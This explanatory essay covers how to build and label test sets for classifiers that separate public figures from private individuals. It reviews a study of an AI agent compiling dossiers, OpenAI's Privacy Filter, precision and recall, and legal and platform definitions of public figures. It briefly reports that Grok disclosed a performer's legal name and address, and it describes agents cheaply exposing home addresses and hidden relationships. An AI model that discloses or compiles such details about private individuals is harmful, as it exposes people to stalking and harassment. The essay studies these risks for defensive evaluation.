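# Building and labelling test sets for classifiers that separate public figures from private individuals

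## What a public-figure classifier decides and how it is tested

A public-figure classifier decides whether to treat a person named in a text as a public figure or a private individual. This decision comes up wherever software drafts, screens or stores text about real people. Listing the meetings a finance minister attended last week is an ordinary task for a chatbot, but doing the same for the minister's neighbour might help a stalker. Similarly, a program that removes personal details from documents should keep the minister's name in a news story but remove the neighbour's.

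Many rules about what may be published about a person depend first on whether that person is a public figure. Status doesn't settle every case, since a minister's medical records are still private and some facts about private individuals can be published. Courts, platforms and ordinary readers also disagree about who counts as a public figure, so a list of names is not enough to test a classifier. Testers have to collect texts that name people, decide which answer is right for each person, run the classifier and count how often it gives that answer.

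### Why the decision matters: the dossier study

Until recently, ordinary people were protected mainly because nobody would pay to investigate them. US law calls this practical obscurity, meaning that publicly available facts stay private in effect because finding and combining them takes so much work. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that protection is left in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*. They built an AI agent, a program that carries out a long task with little supervision, and had it write dossiers on people from sources that anyone can query online. Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* that the agent starts from a name and enough extra detail to rule out namesakes. It could search social media, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that index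 old data leaks, but had no access to closed government or corporate systems.

The agent investigated about 140 volunteers who had agreed in advance, and 89 of them read their full dossier and completed a questionnaire. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Volunteers rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to match the agent's work, which would cost about $2,200 at professional rates, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

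The researchers hired three private investigators and gave them and the agent 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, covering topics such as family, relationships and home address. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. In about four hours they answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16 and scored 78% for $70. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. Seven people is a small sample, and Antipov notes that the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, as they normally would. The exact cost ratio may not hold up, but the gap is so wide that even with considerable error the agent would still be far cheaper for desk research.

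One volunteer in the study by Paleka and colleagues confirmed that the agent had lined up the dates of two relationships and exposed "infidelity I thought was well hidden". The agent found another volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which encoded the street and house number. The median volunteer counted 11 surprising findings, and 27% thought the material could do serious harm. About 97% of volunteers found at least one mistake, which is compatible with the high accuracy rating because each dossier contains so many claims. In a close check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false. In one case, a family had made a Facebook page for its cat, and the agent identified the cat as the volunteer's sister.

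爱范儿 reports that 42% of the volunteers said AI assistants should usually refuse requests for such profiles, while 14% said they should usually help. The researchers want AI companies to treat intrusive investigation of ordinary people as a misuse to guard against, and to test for it before releasing a model. Any such rule implicitly includes a public-figure classifier, even if nobody set out to build one. A reporter checking a senator's property holdings and a stalker looking for an ex-partner's flat may type very similar requests, so the assistant has to work out, among other things, whether the target is an ordinary person.

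Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Profiling for Pennies* that sorting information into public and private no longer captures the risk, because the harm comes from combining items that were each harmless alone. The profiling agent they built reached over 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes for under $3 a person. In their example, a student posts a conference acceptance email with the name masked and later mentions good food near campus. The platform shows which city the post came from, the city has one university, and the conference's public list of accepted papers supplies the name. Their argument is a good objection to labelling pieces of information but a weaker one to labelling people, because if every item in a dossier was already public, an assistant has little to base a refusal on except who the target is and what the requester seems to want.

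### A working system: OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, is a small model that finds personal information in text so that other software can mask it. Anyone may download and modify it. The model labels every token (a word or part of a word) in a single pass, and a second step joins labelled tokens into spans, so that "Ben Morgan" comes out as one name. The model does not look names up in a list of famous people, so its decision about a name can depend only on the surrounding words and what it learned in training.

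In the model card, the technical document released with the model, OpenAI (2026) lists eight categories. Six have names that begin with "private": `private_person` for people's names, and matching labels for phone numbers, postal addresses, email addresses, dates and web addresses. The other two are `secret`, which covers passwords and similar credentials, and `account_number`. Everything else counts as background. The card defines `private_person` as "the name of a private person", including usernames and handles that identify someone specific, but gives no test for who is a private person. The other five "private" categories have the same problem because their definitions use the same phrase. For example, a `private_phone` is a phone number associated with a private person. OpenAI's announcement promotes the model's ability to distinguish public information that should stay from information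 about a private individual, so the model has evidently learned some boundary, but users can only find it by trying cases.

Users cannot easily change which people Privacy Filter treats as private. Its label policy, the written definition and rules that determine which label a case should get, is fixed at training. Settings let a user make the filter mask more or less, but an organisation that wants a different definition of "private person" must train the model further on its own examples.

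The released version is also hard to test as a public-figure classifier because it gives a public figure's name the same background label as the word "table". When it leaves a regional politician's name unmasked, a tester cannot tell from the output whether the model classed the politician as public or failed to detect the name. OpenAI lists uncommon personal names and regional naming conventions among the things the filter tends to miss, so a test that counted every unmasked official as a correct "public" answer would count some missed names as correct. Internally, OpenAI has tuned a version whose labels separate private from public information of the same type. The card's example is `private_address` and `public_address`, the latter for something like an official state residence. A similar pair of labels for names would remove the ambiguity.

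### The two errors

A false-public error is treating a private individual as a public figure. It harms the person named, who usually has no part in the conversation and may never hear of it. CyberScoop reports that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. She was a public figure only under her stage name, so a system that checked only whether she was famous would have made this error. By her account, other AI scrapers then spread the details across the internet, so a later correction does little for the victim of such an error.

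A false-private error occurs when a classifier treats a public figure as a private individual. This harms people who need the text, such as a voter who gets no answer about a candidate or an auditor who receives a document with the responsible official's name blacked out. The official may benefit from the error. OpenAI warns that in settings such as medicine, law and government, a missed span can expose someone and excess masking can remove context that reviewers need.

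A company is more likely to learn of false-private errors than false-public ones, because a user who can't get a straight answer about a senator will complain, while a private individual doesn't know that a stranger has a dossier on them. A company that adjusts its classifier in response to complaints will therefore tend to make more false-public errors. A labelled test set is one of the few ways to count the errors that nobody reports.

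### Precision and recall

Suppose a test set names 200 people, 100 labelled private and 100 labelled public, and a classifier gives these answers:

| | Labelled private | Labelled public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "private" | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Classifier answers "public" | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

If "private" is the class to detect, the 90 private individuals whom the classifier called private are true positives. The 10 private individuals it called public are false negatives, or false-public errors. The 30 public figures it called private are false positives, or false-private errors.

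Recall is the share of private individuals that the classifier labelled private, here 90 / (90 + 10) = 0.90. Precision is the share of its "private" labels that were correct, here 90 / (90 + 30) = 0.75. False-public errors lower recall and false-private errors lower precision, so the two figures separate harms to different people. Testers often combine them into F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.82 in this example. F1 is convenient for ranking systems, but it doesn't show which group the errors harm.

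Precision and recall depend on which class is the target. With "public" as the target, the same table gives a precision of 70/80, or 0.88, and a recall of 70/100, or 0.70. A report of "90% recall" is close to useless unless it names the class.

Precision also changes with the mix of people, even if the classifier does not. In a news archive with 100 private individuals and 1,000 public figures, the same error rates would produce 300 false-private errors, and precision would drop to 90/390, or 0.23, with recall still at 0.90. Replacing the 100 public figures in the table with presidents and film stars might reduce the 30 false-private errors to one. Precision would then rise to 0.99, although the classifier would be no better at recognising a school-board chair.

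A filter that answers "private" for everyone gets a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.5 on the table above. On a test set where every name counts as private, it would get 1.0 on both. Privacy Filter's headline result is an F1 of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark for masking personal information. To score the model, OpenAI counted every name as private by mapping all the benchmark's given names, last names, titles and usernames to `private_person`. The result is therefore evidence that the filter finds names, but almost no evidence about whether it can tell a public figure from a private individual.

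### Ground truth

The columns of the table depend on how somebody labelled each example. The labels that testers score a classifier's answers against are usually called ground truth, and the people who assign them (or the models that stand in for people) are called annotators. The term "ground truth" suggests more certainty than the labels usually have. Whether a string of digits is a working phone number is a matter of fact, but whether the owner of a restaurant that went viral for a week is a public figure depends on a definition and on how somebody reads it.

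Label errors distort the score. If annotators wrongly labelled 10 of the 30 people counted as "false-private errors" as public, the classifier was right about those 10, and correcting the labels raises its precision from 0.75 to 0.83 without any change in its answers. On a test set of 200 people with 10 wrong labels, a classifier that made no mistakes would score 95%. One that scored 97% would disagree with only six labels, so it must have matched at least four of the wrong ones, yet it would rank above the perfect classifier. This is a realistic risk when a classifier has learned from the same kind of annotators who labelled the test set.

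### Which datasets exist

The obvious remedy is to have several people label each case independently and see where they disagree. Two searches in December 2026, one of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web, found no public dataset with several independent public-or-private labels for each named person. Two searches may have missed one, and companies may well hold such data privately.

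The closest match is small, with only 709 English-language tweets. One author labelled them for *Examining the Feasibility of Off-the-Shelf Algorithms for Masking Directly Identifiable Information* (2020), marking people as persons only if they were not public figures. The paper reports that this was hard because local figures, such as mayors, are much less easy to recognise than national ones. The researchers therefore used Twitter's verification mark as a sign of public interest. Only one person labelled the tweets, so there is no way to know which decisions another annotator would have made differently.

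Other projects use a rule to decide who is a public figure. *POLygraph* (2024), a Polish dataset on fake news, treats every detected name as private unless it appears in an index of people drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but it measures whether someone has an entry, and it would class a private individual as public if they shared a name with a footballer. *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (2025) gets its public figures by prompting a language model for the "top N" in 18 fields, from politics to culinary arts, which produces a list of the people the model already knows best.

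Some datasets with relevant-sounding titles don't label whether a person is a public figure. For *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023), annotators marked which phrases to mask in 553 Wikipedia biographies, 22 of which were annotated twice. *Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning* (2022) labels tweets from 15 American public figures for hate speech and includes no private individuals for comparison.

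Disagreement between annotators is better recorded for photographs than for people. *Learning Privacy from Visual Entities* (2025) describes a set of 20,000 images, half labelled by three annotators each and half by five. An older collection, PicAlert, holds Flickr photos that 81 people marked as private, public or undecidable, with at least two people judging each photo. But much of the disagreement is lost before anyone trains or tests a model. *Image Privacy Prediction Using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) drops the undecidable photos. *Uncertainty-aware Personal Assistant for Making Personalized Privacy Decisions* (2022) counts a photo as public only if all its annotators called it public, and as private if even one called it private, so some of its private photos would be public under a majority vote.

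## How courts, platforms and ordinary readers define a public figure

Annotators who label the same person need a shared definition of "public figure". Written definitions already exist, but each has a particular purpose. American judges use one to decide how much a person must prove to win a defamation suit. European regulators use another to decide whether a search engine may keep showing an old article when someone searches for a person's name. Social media companies use their own to decide which insults to take down. None of these definitions was written for a chatbot that someone has asked for a stranger's address, so a tester who borrows one needs to know its original purpose.

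The definitions mostly agree about presidents, and about people nobody has ever written about. They come apart over borderline people, those about whom informed people applying a reasonable definition give different answers. Four invented people will serve as examples from here on:

- A music producer has made a dozen hit songs for other people and gives interviews to trade magazines about the singers he discovered. Hardly anyone outside the business knows his name.
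- A teacher at a private school lost her temper over a parking space one Saturday. A stranger filmed it, nine million people watched, and newspapers printed her name for a week. She has never spoken about it in public.
- A town councillor holds an elected seat in a town of 20,000 and appears in the local paper about once a month.
- A nurse spent one season on a reality show eleven years ago. She still has an account with 140,000 followers, which she no longer uses.

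### From officials to public figures in US law

The American categories originated in a lawsuit over a newspaper advertisement. In it, supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. described abuses by the authorities in Alabama and got several details wrong, including the number of times the police had arrested King. L. B. Sullivan, the Montgomery city commissioner who oversaw the police, sued the *New York Times* for printing the advertisement. It did not name him, but he won $500,000 in the state courts.

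In *New York Times Company v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award and ruled that a public official who sues over a false statement about official conduct must prove "actual malice". The term means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and does not refer to spite. The justices reasoned that critics who had to guarantee every fact would also hold back true criticism, because they might not be able to prove it in court or afford to try.

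The justices thought it clear that an elected city commissioner was a public official, but they declined to say how far down the ranks of government the term reached (Kosseff, *Private or Public*, 2011). Two years later, according to Strasser's *A Family Affair* (2013), they said it covers at least those government employees who have, or appear to have, substantial responsibility for public affairs. The invented councillor therefore counts as a public official, at least when the subject is council business. The teacher doesn't work at a state school because that would make her a harder case.

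In 1967 the Court extended the actual malice rule to people who hold no office. Strasser describes how the two plaintiffs qualified as public figures. Wallace Butts, a former head football coach at the University of Georgia, did so by his position alone, and Edwin Walker did so by throwing himself into a public controversy.

In 1971 three justices proposed applying the rule to any discussion of a matter of public concern, whether the people involved were "famous or anonymous", which would have made a person's status irrelevant in such cases. The plaintiff was a distributor of nudist magazines who had sued a radio station over its reports of his arrest. The three justices' opinion was not binding because it lacked a majority, and in 1974 a majority rejected it.

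Courts still use the categories from that later decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer representing a family who were suing a policeman for killing a relative. A magazine published by the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, called him a "Leninist", falsely implied that he had a criminal record and accused him of framing the policeman. The Court held, by five votes to four, that Gertz was a private individual. It let each state decide what a private individual must prove, so long as the state requires some fault by the publisher. The opinion, most of which appears in *Unprotected Categories*, a chapter of an online law textbook, describes three ways of becoming a public figure.

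An all-purpose public figure has "such pervasive fame or notoriety" that the status applies in every context. The Court required clear evidence before placing anyone in this category. A limited-purpose public figure has that status only for a particular controversy, usually after voluntarily joining it to influence the outcome. The Court also allowed that someone might become a public figure through no purposeful action, but thought such involuntary public figures "must be exceedingly rare".

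The justices gave two reasons for treating public figures differently. The first is that public figures usually have better access to the media, so they can answer a lie without suing. The second, which the Court considered more important, is that most of them have chosen a role that invites comment.

Gertz was a borderline case. He had published books and articles on legal subjects, led civic groups and served briefly on city housing committees. Kosseff reports that the trial judge noted his frequent appearances on radio and television, and the federal appeals court doubted that he was a private figure. In the decision that supplies the definition, the Supreme Court nevertheless held that he was one, giving weight to the fact that none of the prospective jurors had heard of him and that he had never discussed the policeman's case with the press.

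### A test with steps and factors

*Gertz* left lower courts to work out the details. In *Eric Waldbaum, Appellant, v. Fairchild Publications, Inc*, Judge Tamm (1980) set out a procedure for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. That procedure is the closest thing in these opinions to instructions an annotator could follow.

Eric Waldbaum ran Greenbelt, the second-largest consumer cooperative in the United States, until its board dismissed him. A trade paper reported the dismissal and added that Greenbelt had been losing money. Waldbaum sued, saying the claim about losses was false. He admitted that he couldn't prove actual malice, so the case depended on whether he was a public figure.

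Under Tamm's procedure, a judge first asks whether the plaintiff is an all-purpose public figure, a "celebrity" whose name is a "household word". No single factor decides this. The judge may look at surveys of name recognition and at earlier press coverage, and also considers whether other people change their conduct because of what the plaintiff does and whether the plaintiff has tried to avoid attention and succeeded.

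If the answer is no, the judge turns to limited-purpose status, which takes three steps:

1. Identify the controversy. It must be a real dispute that people were already discussing, with consequences for more than the participants. Newsworthiness isn't enough, because the article that prompted the lawsuit would always prove it.
2. Examine the plaintiff's part in it. The plaintiff must have been trying to influence the outcome, or have held a position from which a reasonable person would expect an influence.
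3. Check that the false statement relates to that part.

Throughout, the judge takes the view of a reasonable person looking at all the facts. The editor's beliefs and the plaintiff's opinion of his own fame don't count. Tamm wanted editors and plaintiffs to be able to work out the answer in advance.

Waldbaum had campaigned for unit pricing and readable dates on food, and held meetings open to the press. The court found him a limited-purpose public figure, and he lost the case. Most shoppers had presumably never heard of him, so the invented producer can't count as a private individual just because he is unknown outside his trade.

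The teacher has a better case for being considered a private individual. In 1979 the Supreme Court heard the case of a man who had failed to appear before a grand jury, apparently because of poor health. Rehnquist wrote for the Court that committing a crime does not automatically make someone a public figure, even for comment on the conviction. By the same reasoning, a tantrum over a parking space shouldn't make someone a public figure. Lower courts have also protected people drawn into someone else's dispute. An American television network broadcast a drama in which a character apparently referred to one or both grandparents in a highly publicised custody case as "abusers" of the child. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Murnaghan, upheld the ruling that the grandparents were private individuals.

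Strasser found that other courts have declared plaintiffs involuntary public figures merely because of who their relatives were. He concludes that lower courts have broadened a category the Supreme Court meant to apply to almost no one. The teacher is probably a private individual under American law, but a lawyer could cite decisions to argue otherwise.

### The judges who disagreed about Dr. Luke

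One well-documented recent disagreement is over whether the music producer Lukasz Gottwald, known as Dr. Luke, was a public figure. He signed the singer Kesha Rose Sebert, known as Kesha, to a recording contract in 2005. In 2014 she sued to end their contracts and alleged that he had raped her, which he denied. He sued her for defamation the same day. He would have to prove only negligence if he was a private individual, but actual malice if he was a public figure.

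Three New York courts ruled on the question. All of them were considering the same man and the same period of his life.

| Court | Date | Ruling on his status | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court, New York County | February 2020 | Private individual | One judge |
| Appellate Division | April 2021 | Private individual | 3 to 2 |
| Court of Appeals, the state's highest court | June 2023 | Limited-purpose public figure | 6 to 0; a seventh judge took no part |

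In the first ruling, Judge Jennifer Schecter wrote that Dr. Luke "certainly is not a 'general public figure'", according to Jezebel's *Judge Rules Against Kesha in Ongoing Legal Battle With Dr. Luke*. She reasoned that he might be well known in the music industry but was not a household name. She also found that he was not a limited-purpose public figure, because he had never joined the public debate about sexual assault or the abuse of artists.

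A coalition of 17 media organisations asked the appeals court to reverse the ruling that Dr. Luke was not a public figure. *A court ruled that Kesha's former producer, Dr. Luke, isn't a 'public figure'* (2020), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, summarises the coalition's evidence. By October 2014 he had appeared in 577 articles in more than 50 major publications, and in at least 39 headlines. By 2013 he had written 40 hit songs, and he had more than 200,000 Twitter followers. These figures did not persuade the appeals court, and no American court has set a number of articles at which a person becomes a public figure.

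Three of the five judges in the New York Appellate Division's *Gottwald v Sebert* (2021) agreed with Schecter. They applied a four-part test from an earlier federal case, under which a limited-purpose public figure must have:

- successfully invited public attention to his views in order to influence others before the incident in question;
- voluntarily entered a public controversy related to the lawsuit;
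- taken a prominent position in it;
- kept up regular access to the media.

The majority defined the controversy as sexual assault and the abuse of artists in the entertainment industry. Gottwald had sought publicity for his label, his music and his singers but had not spoken on that subject, so the majority concluded that he met none of the four conditions.

Justice Scarpulla of the New York Appellate Division dissented, joined by Justice Oing. She described the controversy as being about a powerful man in the music business using his financial hold over an artist whose career he controlled. In her view, the allegation concerned the working relationships with young female singers that he had promoted for years. She would have gone further and called him an all-purpose public figure, because he was "a household name to those that matter".

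The majority and Scarpulla also disagreed about basic facts. Scarpulla wrote that Gottwald had been chosen as a judge on the television show *American Idol* and for a star on the Hollywood Walk of Fame. According to a footnote in the majority's opinion, he was not selected as a judge and did not receive a star. The majority thought he had sought publicity for his artists rather than himself, but Scarpulla thought the record plainly contradicted this.

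The Court of Appeals reversed the ruling in *Lukasz Gottwald v. Kesha Rose Sebert*. Judge Garcia wrote for the majority that a person becomes a limited-purpose public figure by purposefully seeking "a continuing public interest" in their activities. Gottwald had sought media attention for himself, his businesses and his artists, and articles and broadcasts had highlighted his relationships with those artists. The court therefore didn't ask whether he had taken part in a debate about sexual assault. Three judges joined Garcia's whole opinion, and Chief Judge Wilson joined the part about Gottwald's status. Judge Rivera reached the same conclusion on his status but dissented on other issues, and Judge Halligan took no part.

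Rivera also objected to the narrower test because nobody accused of assaulting an artist would give interviews on the merits of doing so. Requiring such comments, she argued, would protect powerful people from scrutiny of the conduct they keep quiet about. In a footnote she questioned the household-name standard, asking "Which and how many households count". Her court didn't have to answer that, because limited-purpose status was enough.

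Over the three rulings, four judges thought him a private individual and eight thought him a public figure, at least for this dispute. They disagreed about which test applied, how to describe the controversy and what the record showed, so they were partly answering different questions, and the split should not be read as a one-third error rate. A test set that reported only "8 of 12 said public" would omit these reasons, which a tester needs to decide whether to rewrite the definition, specify the topic or check the facts.

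Labels based on court rulings also depend on when the test set is built. A test set built from New York rulings in 2022 would have labelled Gottwald private, while one built a year later would have labelled him a limited-purpose public figure. He and Kesha announced a settlement on 22 June 2023, nine days after the last ruling, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Dr. Luke v. Kesha*. Because they settled, no jury applied the standard the courts had chosen.

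### Whether the *Gertz* test is worth keeping

Kosseff wants courts to abandon the distinction between public and private figures and make every defamation plaintiff prove actual malice. He argues that courts have often reached different results on very similar facts, and that the classification frequently decides the case, since a plaintiff who doesn't have to prove actual malice is far more likely to win. He also thinks the internet has undermined both of the Supreme Court's reasons for the distinction. Private individuals can now publish a reply without owning a newspaper, and it has become harder to say who has voluntarily entered public life.

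Part of this criticism is older than the internet. In 1971, three justices whose view the Court later rejected in *Gertz* wrote that "we are all 'public' men to some degree". They doubted that most public figures could answer a false story effectively, because newspapers rarely give a denial the prominence of the original claim. Strasser points out that if fame doesn't help people defend themselves, courts could either make everyone prove actual malice when the subject is of public concern or stop requiring it of public figures.

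Strasser calls the case law chaotic but asks the Supreme Court to clarify the categories rather than drop them. Corbelli (1983), in *Fame and Notoriety in Defamation Litigation*, would base status on the activities that gave rise to the comment and count only those that the person had voluntarily put before the public. The teacher would count as a private figure under Corbelli's rule, while Kosseff's would require her to prove actual malice like every other plaintiff.

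The best defence of *Gertz* is that the alternatives are worse. If judges looked only at the topic, as the three justices had proposed, they would have to decide story by story which subjects deserve public attention, a power the *Gertz* majority did not want courts to have. Judging each plaintiff afresh might produce fairer individual results, but they would be unpredictable. Tamm adds that both the press and individuals need predictable rules. Without them, a newspaper unsure of a person's status may drop a true story, and a citizen unsure of the consequences may stay away from a public meeting.

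Justice Blackmun joined the majority in *Gertz* because he thought it more important for the Court to settle on a clear position than for him to keep to his earlier view. He wrote in his concurring opinion, reprinted in *Unprotected Categories*, that he would have kept to that view if the majority had not needed his vote.

Strasser replies that every general rule has the same virtue, so the need for general rules doesn't help anyone choose between them. The Gottwald case is also awkward for defenders of the test, because the courts took nine years after his complaint to settle whether he was a public figure. Still, lawsuits that reach an appeals court are a poor sample for judging how predictable a rule is, since people don't litigate for years over clear cases, such as whether a president is a public figure. The critics have shown that the test works badly on borderline people, but not how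 often it fails on everyone else.

The two reasons behind *Gertz* are not equally useful for a public-figure classifier. The argument that public figures can answer back applies to false statements. A politician can deny an invented bribe, but a denial doesn't help someone whose real address is online, even if they can easily reach reporters. The argument that public figures chose a public role is more useful, but only for information about that role. Kosseff's remedy of treating everyone as a public figure would not work for a classifier, because it would turn every private individual in the test set into a false-public error.

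### Europe: a role in public life

In European law, the question also arises for true information. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish man, complained that searches for his name brought up old newspaper notices about the sale of his property to recover debts. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can ask a search engine to remove such results from searches for their name, even when the original page stays online. As a rule the person's rights outweigh the public's interest in finding the page, but the court made an exception where a particular reason, "such as the role played by the data subject in public life", justifies keeping the result.

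The EU's national privacy regulators published joint guidelines on the ruling later that year. They admitted that nobody could say with certainty what kind of role in public life was enough, but gave politicians, senior officials, business people and members of the regulated professions as examples of people who usually have one. Their rule of thumb was to ask whether access to the information would protect the public against improper public or professional conduct. Google, which receives most of these requests, sorts them into its own categories.

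Under the guidelines, nursing may give the nurse a public role, since it is a regulated profession and patients have an interest in knowing about serious misconduct. Most people would probably say instead that television made her a public figure and nursing made her private again. But knowing the gossip from the show, which is now eleven years old, would not protect anyone. The producer, as a businessman, has a public role in his dealings with singers even if no ordinary listener knows his name.

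The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, instead checks whether national courts have struck a fair balance between a person's private life and a publisher's freedom of expression. In two judgments of February 2012, *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* and *Axel Springer AG v. Germany*, it listed criteria those courts should weigh. These include the report's contribution to a debate of general interest, how well known the person is, what the report is about, the person's earlier conduct towards the press, how the publisher obtained the information and whether it is true, and the form and consequences of publication. When a court has punished the publisher, the severity of the penalty also counts.

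In the second case, a German tabloid had reported the arrest of a television actor for possessing cocaine at the Munich beer festival. The German courts had differed over how well known he was. The judges in Strasbourg said that this is primarily for national courts to assess. They then found him well known enough to count as a public figure, noting that he had played the lead, a police superintendent, in a popular series. They held by twelve votes to five that Germany had violated the publisher's freedom of expression.

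Because fame is only one of the court's criteria, applying them produces a decision about a publication rather than a label for a person. They still contain some guidance on borderline people. The court has said that a private individual unknown to the public can claim particular protection, and that past cooperation with the press doesn't remove all protection. The first point helps the teacher, at least before the video, and the second helps the nurse.

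### Platform rules with numbers

Companies that moderate millions of posts can't weigh each case as a court would, so their definitions tend to contain thresholds. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives private individuals more protection than public figures in its rules on bullying and harassment. It removes only severe attacks on public figures so that people can criticise those in the news.

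As the rules stood in 2024, Meta counted the following as public figures:

- government officials at state and national level, and candidates for those offices;
- people with more than one million fans or followers on social media;
- people who receive substantial news coverage.

Meta had a narrower category of "limited scope" public figures, which covered people known mainly for activism or journalism and people who became famous involuntarily. People in this category kept some of the protection that Meta gives private individuals.

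American law and the European guidelines both treat an elected politician as the clearest example of a public person. Meta's list stops at state level, so a town councillor is a private individual unless the news coverage is "substantial", which the published definition doesn't quantify. This may be sensible for Meta's purpose, because a part-time councillor facing a lot of abuse has no staff like a senator's. But the same rule would be very unsuitable for software that removes private individuals' names from town records, because it could remove the councillors' names too.

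Facebook's thresholds were once much lower. In March 2021 *The Guardian* reported on leaked guidelines for the company's moderators, dated December 2020. Politicians at every level of government counted as public figures, as did anyone with more than 100,000 followers on one account and anyone named in the headline, subtitle or preview of five or more news items within two years. Under those rules the councillor and the nurse were public figures, and so was the teacher until her headlines were two years old. Under the 2024 rules, the same councillor and nurse are private.

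Users could not see those numbers, which became an issue in one of the first cases before the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions. In early 2021 a Facebook user in Russia who supported the protests for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another commenter a "cowardly bot". The target complained, and Facebook removed the comment under a rule that let private individuals, but not public figures, have such insults taken down. The Board agreed that the removal followed the rule but overturned it as an unnecessary restriction on political debate. It also told the company to explain publicly, with examples, who qualifies as a public figure. The case depended on the target's private status rather than on a follower count, and nobody seriously disputed that status. The correct label therefore did not prevent what the Board considered a wrong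 decision.

Annotators agree easily when they label people by numbers such as follower counts, which anyone can look up, but the labels they agree on can be wrong. A follower count measures an audience at one moment on one service. A nurse who abandoned her account long ago may still have many followers, because she has no practical way to remove them.

### What ordinary readers think

Ordinary readers matter because they are often the annotators and because a classifier's mistakes would surprise them. Judges can, in principle, consider whether ordinary people recognise a name. Tamm allowed surveys of name recognition as evidence, and in *Gertz* the jury pool's failure to recognise the plaintiff served as a small, informal survey.

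Both of these measure whether people have heard of somebody, not whether they think that person should count as a public figure. There seems to be no published survey of ordinary readers on the second question that covers a range of named or described people. A reader may never have heard of the head of a national tax office and still think the post makes its holder a public figure. The same reader may recognise the teacher from the video at once and feel that everyone should leave her alone.

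The closest evidence on how ordinary readers define a public figure comes from studies with other aims. In their dossier study, Paleka and colleagues asked volunteers about requests for profiles of people in general, not about who counts as a public figure. The difficulty of recognising mayors reported in the 2020 tweet study is based on one annotator's experience.

Readers would probably rely heavily on whether they knew the name, so the councillor's neighbours would answer differently from people in the next county. Readers would probably also have more sympathy for the teacher than for the producer, because only the producer sought attention. These are guesses, but a tester could check them cheaply by describing the four people to a few hundred readers.

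### The four people under each definition

The table shows how each definition would probably apply to the four invented people, based on the written rules.

| Definition | Producer | Teacher | Councillor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law, all-purpose public figure | No | No | No | No |
| US law, public official or limited-purpose public figure | Public on his work with singers | Probably private | Public on council business | Possibly public on the show, otherwise private |
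| EU search delisting | Public on his business | Private | Public on council business | Public on serious professional misconduct, probably private on the show |
| European Court of Human Rights | Less protection on his work | Strong protection | Less protection on council business | Strong protection, slightly weaker on the show |
| Meta's published rules, 2024 | Unclear: depends on whether trade coverage is "substantial" | Probably a limited-scope public figure | Private | Private |
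| Facebook's leaked guidelines, 2020 | Public if five recent headlines name him | Public for two years | Public | Public |
| Ordinary readers | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The readers' row is blank. Of the other rows, only the first gives everyone the same label, because it counts only celebrities as public figures. A tester who used this definition would have little trouble with annotators but would label most elected politicians as private.

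The choice of definition should depend on what the software does. A program that masks names in public records needs to keep officials visible however obscure they are, so the American rule for public officials is a sensible starting point. Meta's list is a bad one for that purpose, though Meta's rules suit a tool that filters insults. For an assistant that decides whether to compile a profile, the European question of whether someone plays a role in public life fits better, because European law developed it for true information that becomes harmful when strangers can find it by searching for a person's name.

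Many of the legal entries in the table read "public on" a particular topic, because American judges and European regulators seldom call a borderline person public without naming the topic. A classifier like OpenAI's Privacy Filter, however, has to give one answer for each name in a text.

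## Deciding exactly what is labelled

Before labelling starts, a tester has to decide whether each label covers a person in general or only one topic, date or statement, because changing this later means relabelling every case. The tester also has to decide which answers annotators can give.

### One name, several answers

The simplest unit to label is the person. Annotators read a name and a short description, then mark the person once as public or private. This takes little work, and it suits cases where a user asks an assistant for everything about a stranger, because such a request names no topic. It works badly for people like a teacher who went viral or a former reality-show contestant.

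Suppose the label policy asks the European question, whether the information bears on a role the person has in public life. Suppose also that the teacher joins the town council ten years after the video. The answers would probably look like this:

| Statement | In the year of the video or the show | Eleven years later |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher shouted at someone over a parking space | Private | Disputed, because she is now a councillor |
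| The teacher's home address | Private | Private |
| The nurse quarrelled with another contestant on the show | Public | Probably private |
| The nurse's employer has just found her guilty of serious misconduct | Public | Public |
| The nurse has just divorced | Private | Private |

No single label works for the nurse, because labelling her "public" would expose her divorce, while labelling her "private" would hide a finding that her patients have good reason to know about. Adding a date alone doesn't solve this, because the divorce and the finding need different labels in the same year. People also don't always become more private with time. The teacher's outburst was a private matter when it happened, but some voters would want to know about it once she held office.

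If the policy uses dates, it has to say which date counts. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* describes anonymised requests to delist pages from searches for a person's name. One concerned 12 pages about banned nationalist lyrics on a fraternity's invitation. Google delisted all of them because the person had been a student at the time and had no part in politics. A politician asked Google to delist 11 pages from 2012 about allegedly illegal professional conduct, and Google kept them all because of the politician's current role. Google considered the first person's position when the events happened, but the politician's position when the request arrived. Annotators told only to "judge the person's status" could defend either date. For a chatbot, the date of the user's request seems the better choice, since that is when an answer can do harm.

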